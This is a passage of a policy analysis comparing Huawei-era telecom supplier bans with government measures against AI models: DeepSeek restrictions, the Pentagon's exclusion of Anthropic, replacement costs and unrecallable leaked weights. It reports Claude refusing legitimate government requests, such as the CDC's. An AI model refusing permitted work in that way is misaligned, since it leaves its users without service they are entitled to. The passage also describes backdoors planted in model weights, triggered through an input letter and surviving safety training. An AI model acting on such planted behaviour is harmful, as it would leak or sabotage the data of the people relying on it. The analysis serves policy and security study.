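5. Operators remove the listed suppliers' components from the key parts of their networks. The suppliers also lose access to related public contracts and EU funding, to European cybersecurity certificates, and to work on cybersecurity standards. An operator that keeps using banned components risks a fine of up to 7% of its group's worldwide turnover.
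6. A supplier from a designated country can ask for an exemption, and the Commission must answer within nine months.

The proposal names no country, but some of its criteria fit China closely. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within two days of learning about them. A government that learns of a flaw before it is fixed could use it to attack other countries' networks.

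The procedure gives suppliers few chances to defend themselves. Before the Commission lists a supplier, the supplier can comment only on where it is based and who owns or controls it. To win an exemption, it must prove that its home state could not exercise undue interference in any way, which few companies could prove about their own government. The law firm CMS adds in *Building on shaky foundations* that the Commission would struggle to explain its decisions publicly without revealing intelligence, so suppliers would have no effective remedy in court. CMS proposes returning these decisions to the member states and strengthening their voluntary coordination. That would remove the legal difficulty but keep the arrangement that Sweden blames for fragmentation.

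### The retreat from naming countries

Member states' first objections were about how power would be divided between the EU and national governments. At the June meeting, Spain, Portugal and Estonia wanted national governments to keep a substantial role in assessing the risks. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reports that several governments had already asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had the authority to adopt such a law.

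At the end of November 2026, the member states reportedly dropped country designation altogether. Le Monde Informatique and Kitson, both relying on reporting by Politico, attribute the decision to fear of Chinese economic retaliation. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, had said in April that it would have to take countermeasures if the EU adopted the proposal and discriminated against Chinese companies.

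Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the retreat, arguing that the EU could lose geopolitical influence by failing to name high-risk adversaries. The governments respond that they can still ban individual companies. Kitson reports that under the new approach, the EU would consider risks from foreign countries when it assesses each strategic sector, without singling out any one country.

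As of early December 2026, the proposal is not law. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* explains that the Parliament and the member states have an equal say, so they must agree on one text. The removal deadline is also unsettled because the governments want more flexibility than the Commission proposed, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

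If country designation is dropped, the negotiators need another test for listing suppliers, because under the January text a supplier normally joins the list through its connection to a designated country. They could build on an exceptional procedure already in the text, which would allow the Commission to ban one company's components if those components posed a significant risk to at least three member states. The Commission would first have to consult the member states and hear the company.

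### American lists and orders

The US Congress began by naming five Chinese companies in Section 889 of the defence act for 2019: Huawei, ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Three other measures extend the restrictions to private networks, commercial transactions and federal purchasing more generally.

| Instrument | Who decides | On what basis | What follows | How a company can respond |
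|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 (2018) | Congress; the defence secretary can add Chinese companies | Congress's own judgement; for additions, a reasonable belief that the company has ties to the Chinese government | Federal agencies may not buy the equipment or hire contractors that use it | Challenge the law in court |
| FCC Covered List (2020 law) | Congress or a national security body; the FCC publishes the list | A finding of unacceptable risk to national security | No federal subsidies for the equipment, and no approval of new models for sale | Challenge the FCC in court |
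| Commerce Department supply-chain rules (2019 order) | The commerce secretary | A link to a "foreign adversary", and an undue or unacceptable risk | A ban or conditions on a transaction or a class of products | Reply before a final decision on a transaction; go to court |
| Federal acquisition security orders (2018 law) | A council of agencies recommends; the homeland security, defence or intelligence chief orders | An assessment of supply-chain risk, which may be secret | Agencies exclude a supplier or remove its products | Reply within 30 days; petition a federal appeals court |

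Section 889 covers a contractor's own equipment, so a company that uses Huawei equipment as an essential part of its systems can lose federal work even if that work does not involve the equipment. Congress exempted components that cannot route users' traffic or make its contents visible. This exemption resembles the specific assessment that Ćapeta asks for, but Congress wrote it once, in general terms, for all five companies.

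Companies have had little success challenging these lists in court. Huawei argued that Section 889 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the American constitution forbids. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020, holding that Congress was choosing whom the government does business with, not punishing Huawei. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the FCC's listing of Hikvision and Dahua cameras, but found that the agency had defined "critical infrastructure" too broadly and told it to revise the definition. In these cases the judges were willing to limit the scope of a restriction, but they left the judgement about the supplier to Congress and the security agencies.

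The Commerce Department keeps a list of foreign adversaries, which includes China and Russia. To block a transaction, it must find both that the supplier is connected to one of them and that the transaction poses an unacceptable risk. It first used this power to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it banned those of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. In January 2025 it applied the same power to a whole class of products, barring certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software from internet-connected cars.

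Federal acquisition orders can apply to a supplier from any country. The first public order, in September 2025, excluded products of the Swiss software company Acronis from the intelligence agencies' contracts. A rule that covered only adversary countries could have missed Acronis.

### Countries, companies or neutral criteria

Designating a country covers all its suppliers at once, including companies that do not yet exist, and warns operators before they sign contracts. But it also includes suppliers that pose little risk, and it is hard to reconcile with Ćapeta's demand for a specific assessment. It also turns a decision about equipment into a dispute between governments, which the EU's members appear to have been unwilling to accept.

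Naming a company makes it easier to connect the restriction to evidence and to give the company a hearing. But a list of names is always incomplete. A new supplier from the same country can sell freely until an official adds it, and a listed company can sell a product line to an unlisted buyer. Naming companies may also fail to satisfy the company's home government. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the November retreat, but China's Ministry of Commerce had also asked the EU to delete or substantially revise its criteria for high-risk suppliers.

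With neutral criteria, governments don't have to name anyone in advance and can assess suppliers from friendly countries too. Armangau notes that the EU could in theory use its framework to examine American suppliers. But these criteria create uncertainty. CMS expects cautious buyers to avoid any supplier that the Commission might list later, so a company could lose the market without a decision it could challenge. Criteria can also amount to a ban, as Australia's did for Huawei and ZTE in 2018.

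A decision is probably easiest to defend when officials apply published criteria to a named company and a particular use of its equipment. The supplier then has something definite to answer, and a court has something definite to review. Such decisions are slow, however, and they do not solve the problem of secret evidence.

### The objection that the tests are political

China's Ministry of Commerce calls "non-technical risk" subjective and arbitrary. It argues that the EU proposal could break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules against favouring some trading partners over others and against treating foreign goods worse than domestic ones. China raised the complaint at a WTO meeting in Geneva in June 2026, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). As an alternative, a Chinese trade body quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese business community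 says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026) asks the EU for "technology neutrality" and rules based on performance, so that regulators would judge equipment by what it does, regardless of where it comes from. Huawei makes a similar case for "verifiable" security.

WTO rules contain exceptions for essential security interests, but governments disagree about how far these extend in peacetime. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that it could review whether a government had met the conditions for using an exception.

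The main reply to the Chinese objection is that a supplier's legal exposure is a risk even if nobody has found a fault. A supplier can change its equipment through updates after any test, and an operator needs years to replace that equipment, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Security vetting of individuals follows the same principle, since a person who has done nothing wrong can fail it because someone else could put pressure on them.

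This reply shows that exposure matters, but not how large the risk is. Every supplier is exposed to some state, so a government that restricts only Chinese companies needs further reasons. It might cite China's record of cyberattacks, its lack of independent courts, or the importance of the equipment. China is right that judging a foreign state this way is partly political. The judgement can still be correct, but it should rest on evidence about the risk. Fear of trade retaliation has no bearing on whether a supplier is safe, yet it reportedly led the EU's members to soften their law.

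### Applying the criteria to hosts of model weights

A government could use the same four criteria to decide which companies may host closed weights, but it would have to weigh them differently. The home state's power to compel the company would matter most. To carry out an order, Huawei would have to act inside another company's network, where the operator might notice. A host already has the weights on its machines and could copy them without disturbing the service. Technical faults would still be important because thieves could exploit them. Dependence would matter less for secrecy, because even a developer that can easily change hosts cannot be sure that the old host has deleted the weights.

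A supplier's nationality would also be a less reliable guide to whether it can be trusted with model weights. Huawei's critics worried mainly about one state, China, because the company has its headquarters there. An American cloud company with a data centre in another country must obey the laws of both, and officials in either might demand the weights.

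## Supplier bans applied to AI models and their developers

American officials have used supplier rules against both a foreign AI developer and a domestic one. In December 2025 Congress banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models from defence systems, much as it had banned Huawei's equipment. In March 2026 the Pentagon used supply-chain laws to exclude Anthropic, an American developer whose models it was already using.

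### Measures against Chinese models

Governments first acted against DeepSeek's app. Texas banned it from state-owned devices in January 2025, days after it became popular, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. That month Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's apps and web services from their systems. Taiwan and the Czech Republic also barred public bodies from using DeepSeek. These orders keep official data away from DeepSeek's servers in China, but they leave private companies free to use the app or download the weights.

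Section 1532 of the American defence law orders DeepSeek's removal from Pentagon systems and also prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Contractors may not use such AI either, though the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as scientific research.

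The law firm Freshfields compares this ban with Section 889, the 2018 measure against Huawei. It says the new rule bans using covered AI while carrying out defence and intelligence contracts. On that reading, the rule is narrower than Section 889, which also covers equipment in unrelated parts of a contractor's business. Contractors still have to investigate who developed and owns each model, because the definition covers more than DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* notes that the definition also includes companies on certain government lists.

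Section 1532 does not bind civilian departments such as the Treasury. In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton was still asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for broader limits on contractors' use of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. By then two House committees had opened a joint investigation into American companies' growing use of these models, ChinaTechNews.com's *The AI Race Between Washington And Beijing Continues* (2026) reports.

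Some of the calls for action cite Huawei directly. In their *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on Deepseek Opensource model* (August 2025), published by Senator Young's office, seven senators recalled that Congress had paid to remove Huawei hardware after finding that it "could contain backdoors". They asked Lutnick to look for backdoors in Chinese open models, and for threats from data that the applications send back to China. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek the next month, but its hijacking and jailbreak tests do not look for planted backdoors.

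In December 2025, nine other lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese firms to its list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military, according to Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge War Department to List Chinese Tech Firms* (2025). The request has no legal effect unless the Pentagon acts on it.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department added Zhipu, a major Chinese AI developer now called Z.ai, to its Entity List. The listing restricts sales to Z.ai but not the use of its models, and anyone can still download the weights of its GLM-5.2 model.

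The White House has reportedly considered an executive order on liability for American companies that host Chinese models, but no such order appears to be in force as of early December 2026. Like the 5G bans, such liability would have the advantage of acting on a small number of large companies within the government's reach, but a business could respond by running the weights on its own machines.

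### The argument for open models

Supporters of open models reply that American businesses have good reasons to use Chinese ones. The models often cost far less than American systems, and the performance gap has narrowed. A company that holds the weights can also adapt them and keep using them whatever the supplier or a government later decides.

The export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 made this last point more persuasive. In a letter reported by CyberScoop, a group of senators warned that customers could come to see American models as unreliable if an opaque government process could suddenly cut off access. They added that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List nearly doubled while the controls were in force, though share prices move for many reasons, so this is only suggestive. The senators also wrote that Hugging Face, an American company that distributes open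 models, had to rely on a Chinese open-weight model during a security breach because of the guardrails on American frontier models.

These arguments support open-weight models from any country, not only Chinese ones. An American model with published weights would give its users the same control. In his letter, Cotton asks for stronger support for American AI as well as restrictions. A ban would cost businesses much less if they had a good domestic substitute.

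### One Chinese model used in three ways

Where a Chinese model runs determines how much of the case against Huawei applies to it. Suppose an American insurance company uses a Chinese open-weight model to read customers' letters and draft replies. The letters contain names, addresses and medical details.

If the insurer uses the model through the developer's own service in China, all three fears about Huawei remain. The insurer sends every letter to computers in China, where the developer can read and store it and the intelligence services can demand it. The developer can replace the model without notice or give the insurer worse answers than other customers, and the insurer has no model file to check. The developer, the Chinese government or the American government could also end the service at any time. The developer has even more control than Huawei had over a base station, since it keeps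 the machines.

If the insurer runs a downloaded copy on an American cloud, most of the fear of spying disappears, because the letters go to an American company and a weight file cannot send data to its developer. Data could still leak in two ways. Some models come with extra code that might send data out if the insurer runs it without checking it. And if the insurer lets the model send emails or open web pages, a behaviour planted in training could make it pass on what it has read.

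Once the insurer has its own copy of the weights, the developer can sabotage the model only through something it planted before publication. An attacker could activate a hidden trigger by getting it into the model's input, for example in a letter to the insurer. The insurer's dependence on the developer is mild because its copy keeps working whatever happens in Beijing, but it needs the developer or a competitor for a better version.

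**When the model is the base of a fine-tuned product**, a software company downloads it, trains it further on examples of insurance letters, and sells the result to the insurer under its own brand. The risk of spying depends on where the software company runs the product. A hidden trigger may survive the extra training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted triggers in language models and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them. Dependence on the model's developer is lower still, since the software company can use the same examples to train a different base model.

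The insurer may also not know that a fine-tuned product is based on a Chinese model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so their hash no longer matches that of the published file. A ban that extended to such products would rely on suppliers to disclose which model they had built on.

Banning the developer's online service would remove the risks of spying through it and of a sudden cut-off. Only the fear of planted behaviour justifies banning the weights. Section 1532 defines covered AI by who developed it, so the ban covers a copy on an isolated American server as well as the Chinese service. That is defensible for the Pentagon, which has other models and would suffer badly if someone triggered planted behaviour, but harder to justify for an insurer. Congress could exempt models that run without any outside connection, much as Section 889 exempts components that cannot expose users' traffic.

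### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires on it without a human decision.

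In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

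Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. The Pentagon might instead declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon made its formal determination on 3 March and gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreement on a contract.

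The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
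| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late 2026 | Court set the designation aside; Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected an appeal | Exclusion stands; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252. She read the law as covering covert acts, such as inserting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic was hostile enough that it might sabotage a future version of the model. Lin found no evidence linking the contract dispute to sabotage.

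Michael had warned in the assessment that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the model is on Pentagon systems. It also cannot see what users type. Anthropic is therefore in nearly the same technical position as the Chinese developer whose weights the insurer has downloaded. The government eventually dropped the claim about remote shutdown and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

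Lin also found serious procedural faults. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, and the record contained no sign that he had. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. He completed it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

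The government conceded that Hegseth's order to contractors had no legal basis. Its lawyers had also told the court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That position is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a poisoned model could plant flaws in such software.

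### The appeals ruling and the dissent

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A month later, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel accepted a similar argument.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), began with the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which stop it from performing certain tasks and had blocked requests from government users more than once. A dispute had then arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority held that the Pentagon's uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as needed was a national security risk under the 2018 Act.

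This reasoning applies even if the developer has no access to the model after delivery. In 5G, officials feared what a supplier might do later through updates and maintenance, but an AI developer shapes a model's behaviour during training, before the customer receives the weights.

This argument is easier to make under the wording of the 2018 Act than under the older law. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design to deny or disrupt its use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that the record of Congress's deliberations points to different threats.

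The majority also rejected the constitutional claims that had succeeded in California. It held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing she had already called the designation an overreach and seen no evidence of malice. Malice matters because the Act's main examples, sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, describe deliberate harm, and neither fits well when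 a company openly tells its customer what its product will not do.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. He noted that in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

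### Foreign-supplier rules used on a domestic company

The majority is right that unpredictable refusals are a problem for an army, because a commander can't use software that rejects a lawful request during an operation, whatever the developer's motives. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so this reasoning does not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. Some refusals are also easy to fix. In 2025 Claude rejected requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to correct the problem.

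Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in refusing to sign the Pentagon's terms. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have responded by buying from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The government replied that ordinary purchasing decisions would not cover Anthropic's work as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael's assessment never mentioned this concern, and that existing procurement rules appeared to cover subcontractors.

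The quick procedure in Section 3252 also assumes a foreign target. It omits the usual protections for a contractor facing exclusion. Lin wrote that this is presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no constitutional right to a hearing. An American company has that right, and a hearing is also useful to the government. If the Pentagon had heard from Anthropic before acting, it might have discovered its mistake about remote shutdown.

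Governments distrusted Huawei because another state could secretly give it orders, whereas the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic because of a policy the company had openly defended. Broad wording such as "any person" is useful against a risky supplier from a friendly country, but it also lets officials use a security power to win a commercial dispute. One safeguard is to have someone other than the buyer write the risk assessment. In the Huawei case, British ministers took advice from the NCSC, which was not buying the equipment.

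The government's conduct also weakened its case. It threatened to declare Anthropic indispensable in the same week it called the company a danger. In April, during the court fight over the designation, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

Other countries can apply the majority's reasoning to American suppliers. If a developer's influence over its model is a security risk even when the developer and the customer are in the same country, a foreign defence ministry has more reason to worry about Claude or GPT, whose developers also answer to the American government.

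## The cost of removing a supplier, and why leaked weights cannot be recalled

When a government decides to distrust a supplier, the supplier's products are often already in use. The United States, Britain and Germany have all had to remove Huawei equipment from working networks, which costs far more than keeping it out. Removing an AI model is usually easier, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been stolen.

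### The American removal programme

In 2020 Congress set up a programme to pay smaller carriers for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress first limited the money to providers with 2 million or fewer customers, then raised the limit to 10 million and added schools, libraries and health care providers that run broadband networks. Only equipment dating from before July 2020 qualified.

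Congress appropriated $1.9 billion to reimburse carriers for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. Carriers asked for $5.6 billion, of which the FCC had accepted $4.98 billion as reasonable by July 2022, according to Next TV's *FCC Is $3 Billion Short on Rip-and-Replace Funds*. The FCC gave priority to carriers with up to 2 million customers, but could cover only about 39.5% of their approved costs. It turned down the network company Level 3 because no money was left.

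The shortfall lasted more than two years. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the smaller carriers then received full funding. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 from a sale of radio spectrum, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports.

Most carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish. In June, the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) reported that 53 of 126 projects (42%) were complete. By the end of May, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the approved costs, though claims can lag behind the work. It had also given 26 carriers up to six more months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*. Level 3, which eventually received some money, has until May 2027.

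### What makes removal slow

A base station has radio units on the mast and a computer, called the baseband unit, that processes their signals. The link between them often works only with one manufacturer's equipment, so an operator that removes a Huawei baseband unit usually has to replace the radios too. Most early 5G networks also depend on 4G base stations for their control signals, and operators generally bought both from the same company. Removing the 5G equipment can therefore mean replacing the 4G equipment at the same site.

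The network has to keep working while a supplier's equipment is being replaced, so engineers install the new equipment and move customers over to it before dismantling the old. In July 2020, executives from BT and Vodafone told British MPs that they needed at least five years, and that a faster removal would leave customers without a signal.

American carriers report more ordinary obstacles. In the latest updates to the FCC, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% cited labour shortages, 15% bad weather, and 11% problems with permits or access to sites. Carriers stop filing updates once they finish, so the increase may be partly because the remaining projects are the harder ones.

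Four carriers won further extensions in September, and the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement* (2026) describes their difficulties. Copper Valley Wireless in Alaska had removed all its Chinese equipment but was still connecting two gateways in its new core, which required three organisations to agree on a network addressing scheme. Country Wireless in Wisconsin had five towers left. The towers' owner allowed only crews it had certified, and the scheduled crew withdrew. NfinityLink found that its new core equipment did not support the necessary protocols. A second vendor missed its delivery date, and a third needed up to 12 months because data centre construction had made the equipment scarce. The FCC extended NfinityLink's deadline to March 2027.

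Even disposal is hard to verify. A Utah provider admitted it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment, and paid $11,000 to settle, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

### Staged deadlines in Britain and Germany

Britain gave its operators seven and a half years, from July 2020 to the end of 2027, to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. It set an earlier deadline for the network core, which ministers later moved from January to December 2023. Oliver Dowden told Parliament in 2020 that the restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. BT estimated its own share at about £500 million. Unlike the small American carriers, British operators pay for the work themselves.

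Germany also began with the most sensitive parts. The deadline for the core network is the end of 2026, and operators then have until the end of 2029 to replace the critical functions of Chinese management software in their access and transport networks. The agreement does not require them to remove the radios. Strand Consult's *Fact-Check* estimates that 58% of German mobile sites still use Huawei 5G radio equipment, close to the share in late 2024. Germany has avoided most of the cost of removal by leaving most of the equipment in place. Whether this compromise is reasonable depends on how much harm someone could do through a radio managed by another company's software.

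### The dispute over the EU's 36 months

EU member states have reportedly dropped the plan to designate countries but would keep the power to order removal. Telecompaper reports that they want the European Commission's proposed 36-month limit to depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives. El Español reports that Spain wants four years and the European Parliament wants two.

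The two-year period is probably not the Parliament's final position. A provisional timetable seen by Tar and Newman (2026) puts the committee vote in January 2027 and the full Parliament's vote in March.

The time operators have to remove the equipment also depends on the starting date. Strand Consult, a consultancy that has long criticised operators for keeping Chinese equipment, expects the law to take effect in 2028 and removal to finish around 2031. It counts from 2018, when the risk became a major political issue in Europe, which gives operators 13 years. Operators reply that until now they have had to follow only national rules, which in several countries allowed them to keep buying from Huawei. Both accounts are accurate, but the longer a government lets operators choose whether to follow a warning, the more equipment they later have to remove.

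### Operators' estimates and their critics

*The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (GSMA Intelligence, 2026) puts the direct cost of the EU's plan at €30–40 billion. It is the largest study of what the plan would cost operators, and was paid for by seven operator groups, including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Vodafone. The Commission had estimated €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years. In *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official*, Huang (2026) attributes much of the gap to the Commission counting only mobile networks. A KPMG study for the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU produced a higher estimate still.

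| Estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | EU mobile networks | €10–13 billion |
| GSMA Intelligence, mobile part | EU mobile networks | €16–22 billion |
| GSMA Intelligence, total | EU mobile, fixed and transport networks | €30–40 billion |
| KPMG | Losses of EU telecoms operators and related businesses, 2026–2030 | €57.4 billion |
| Strand Consult | Huawei 5G radio equipment in Germany | €2.5 billion |

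For mobile networks alone, the industry's figure is about 60–70% higher than the Commission's. GSMA Intelligence collected costs from the seven groups, which serve nearly half the EU's mobile connections, and used them to estimate costs for the rest of the market. Its upper figure assumes that the other operators face the same average cost per connection. That is probably too high, because 71% of the surveyed operators had launched a network with high-risk suppliers' equipment in the past ten years, compared with 51% of the others. But the study leaves out some costs, such as the remaining value of discarded equipment and disruption to service.

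Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, director of the think tank ECIPE, raised a more basic objection, calling the estimates "gross, not incremental", according to TechRadar's *EU's Huawei purge could cost taxpayers a staggering €40 billion*. Operators already replace their equipment regularly. Suppose a €50,000 radio site lasts ten years and a deadline forces the operator to replace it after seven. The operator pays €50,000 but loses only three years of use, worth about €15,000. Lee-Makiyama thinks the industry's total would be close to the Commission's if it excluded replacements that would have happened anyway.

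Strand Consult bases its German figure on about 46,000 sites at €50,000 each, which comes to €2.3 billion, slightly less than its published total. It presents the cost as modest, at about €29 per German resident. Its numbers also show why operators object to a short deadline. It expects Deutsche Telekom to pay €1.1 billion, and estimates that the company normally invests about €300 million a year in German radio networks. Over three years, the replacement alone would exceed that entire budget.

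The two sides also disagree about prices. GSMA Intelligence predicts that mobile equipment would cost 24% more with fewer suppliers competing, and that higher prices for all types of equipment would add €8.5 billion to operators' costs by 2030. Strand Consult replies that Europe buys only about 12% of the world's radio network equipment, and that prices fell over two decades while the number of major suppliers shrank from more than twenty to a handful. But Huawei was one of the suppliers competing during those years, so the fall in prices does not settle whether removing it would raise them.

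The industry has probably overstated the cost to society, though not what some companies would have to pay within three years. According to Strand Consult, about 30 of the EU's 100 or so 5G networks still depend heavily on high-risk suppliers. It points to Denmark, where two of the three networks once relied on such suppliers and 5G service now ranks among Europe's best. Danish operators changed suppliers while upgrading from 4G, which is cheaper than replacing recently installed 5G equipment.

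### Replacing an AI model

Replacing an AI model doesn't require work on masts, as replacing Huawei's 5G equipment does. A company that uses a model remotely can send its requests to another provider, and one that runs downloaded weights can load a different file. Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek, and the Pentagon later gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude. These deadlines show what officials thought feasible, but not how long the work took or what it cost.

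Most of the work lies in what the customer has built around the model. Consider again the insurer that uses a fine-tuned Chinese model to answer letters. To change models, it has to:

1. train the new model on its collection of example letters
2. rewrite instructions that suited the old model's habits
3. check that the new model can operate the insurer's other software, such as its claims database
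4. test the replies before customers receive them

Testing can take longer than training. Suppose the insurer has 2,000 test letters and both models answer 97% of them correctly. Each model gets 60 letters wrong, but the two sets may differ. Staff who had learned to catch the old model's mistakes would then have to look for new ones.

Official approval can take even longer. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, so an agency that handles secret material can switch suppliers quickly only if it has already approved an alternative. An insurer not bound by such rules might switch within weeks if it has kept its examples and tests, but would need much longer if a contractor holds them.

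Sharma considers today's dependence on Chinese models shallow, because a ministry could retrain on an American model by the next quarter. Developers in Southeast Asia already build their regional models on both American and Chinese ones. She also says that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. But she warns that fine-tuned versions, software tools and trained engineers could accumulate around Chinese models faster than users can move away. Her warning is a forecast, and there is little public data on what switching costs today. Huawei's history makes it plausible, since operators became dependent by buying each generation of equipment to work with the last.

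Governments also have less power to make private users switch. Sharma doubts that a US ban on downloading models would be lawful, and notes that Congress has restricted Chinese models only through the government's own purchasing.

### Copies that nobody can recall

An organization can remove a model from its own computers by deleting the files, but recovering a stolen model would mean deleting every copy held by others. A thief can copy a one-terabyte weight file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours, and each copy works as well as the original.

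Deleting most copies of a stolen model achieves much less than removing most of a supplier's equipment. An operator that removes 95 of 100 suspect base stations leaves an attacker with only five to use. If the police delete 95 of 100 stolen copies, each remaining copy still contains the whole model, and its holder can replace the deleted ones within days.

Suppose there are 50 copies, and investigators have a 95% chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others. The chance that they delete all 50 is

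0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. Real investigators would do worse, because they would not know how many copies existed, and the thief could make more during the search.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan, using a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass it on. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those on private computers.

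Removing Huawei equipment late has been expensive, but it works, although it can't recover data already copied. After model weights leak, a government can prosecute the thief, press websites and cloud companies to remove the file, and warn likely victims. These steps may slow the model's spread among casual users, but they achieve little against a foreign intelligence service that has the file and its own chips.

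### Whether leaked weights lose their value

The best argument against treating a leak as a permanent disaster is that models age quickly. If users depend on a supplier mainly for its next release, as Sharma argues, a thief with one set of weights still can't give them that release. LLaMA fits this argument. Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for general download in July 2023, less than five months after the leak, and by then a competitor had little reason to want the stolen version.

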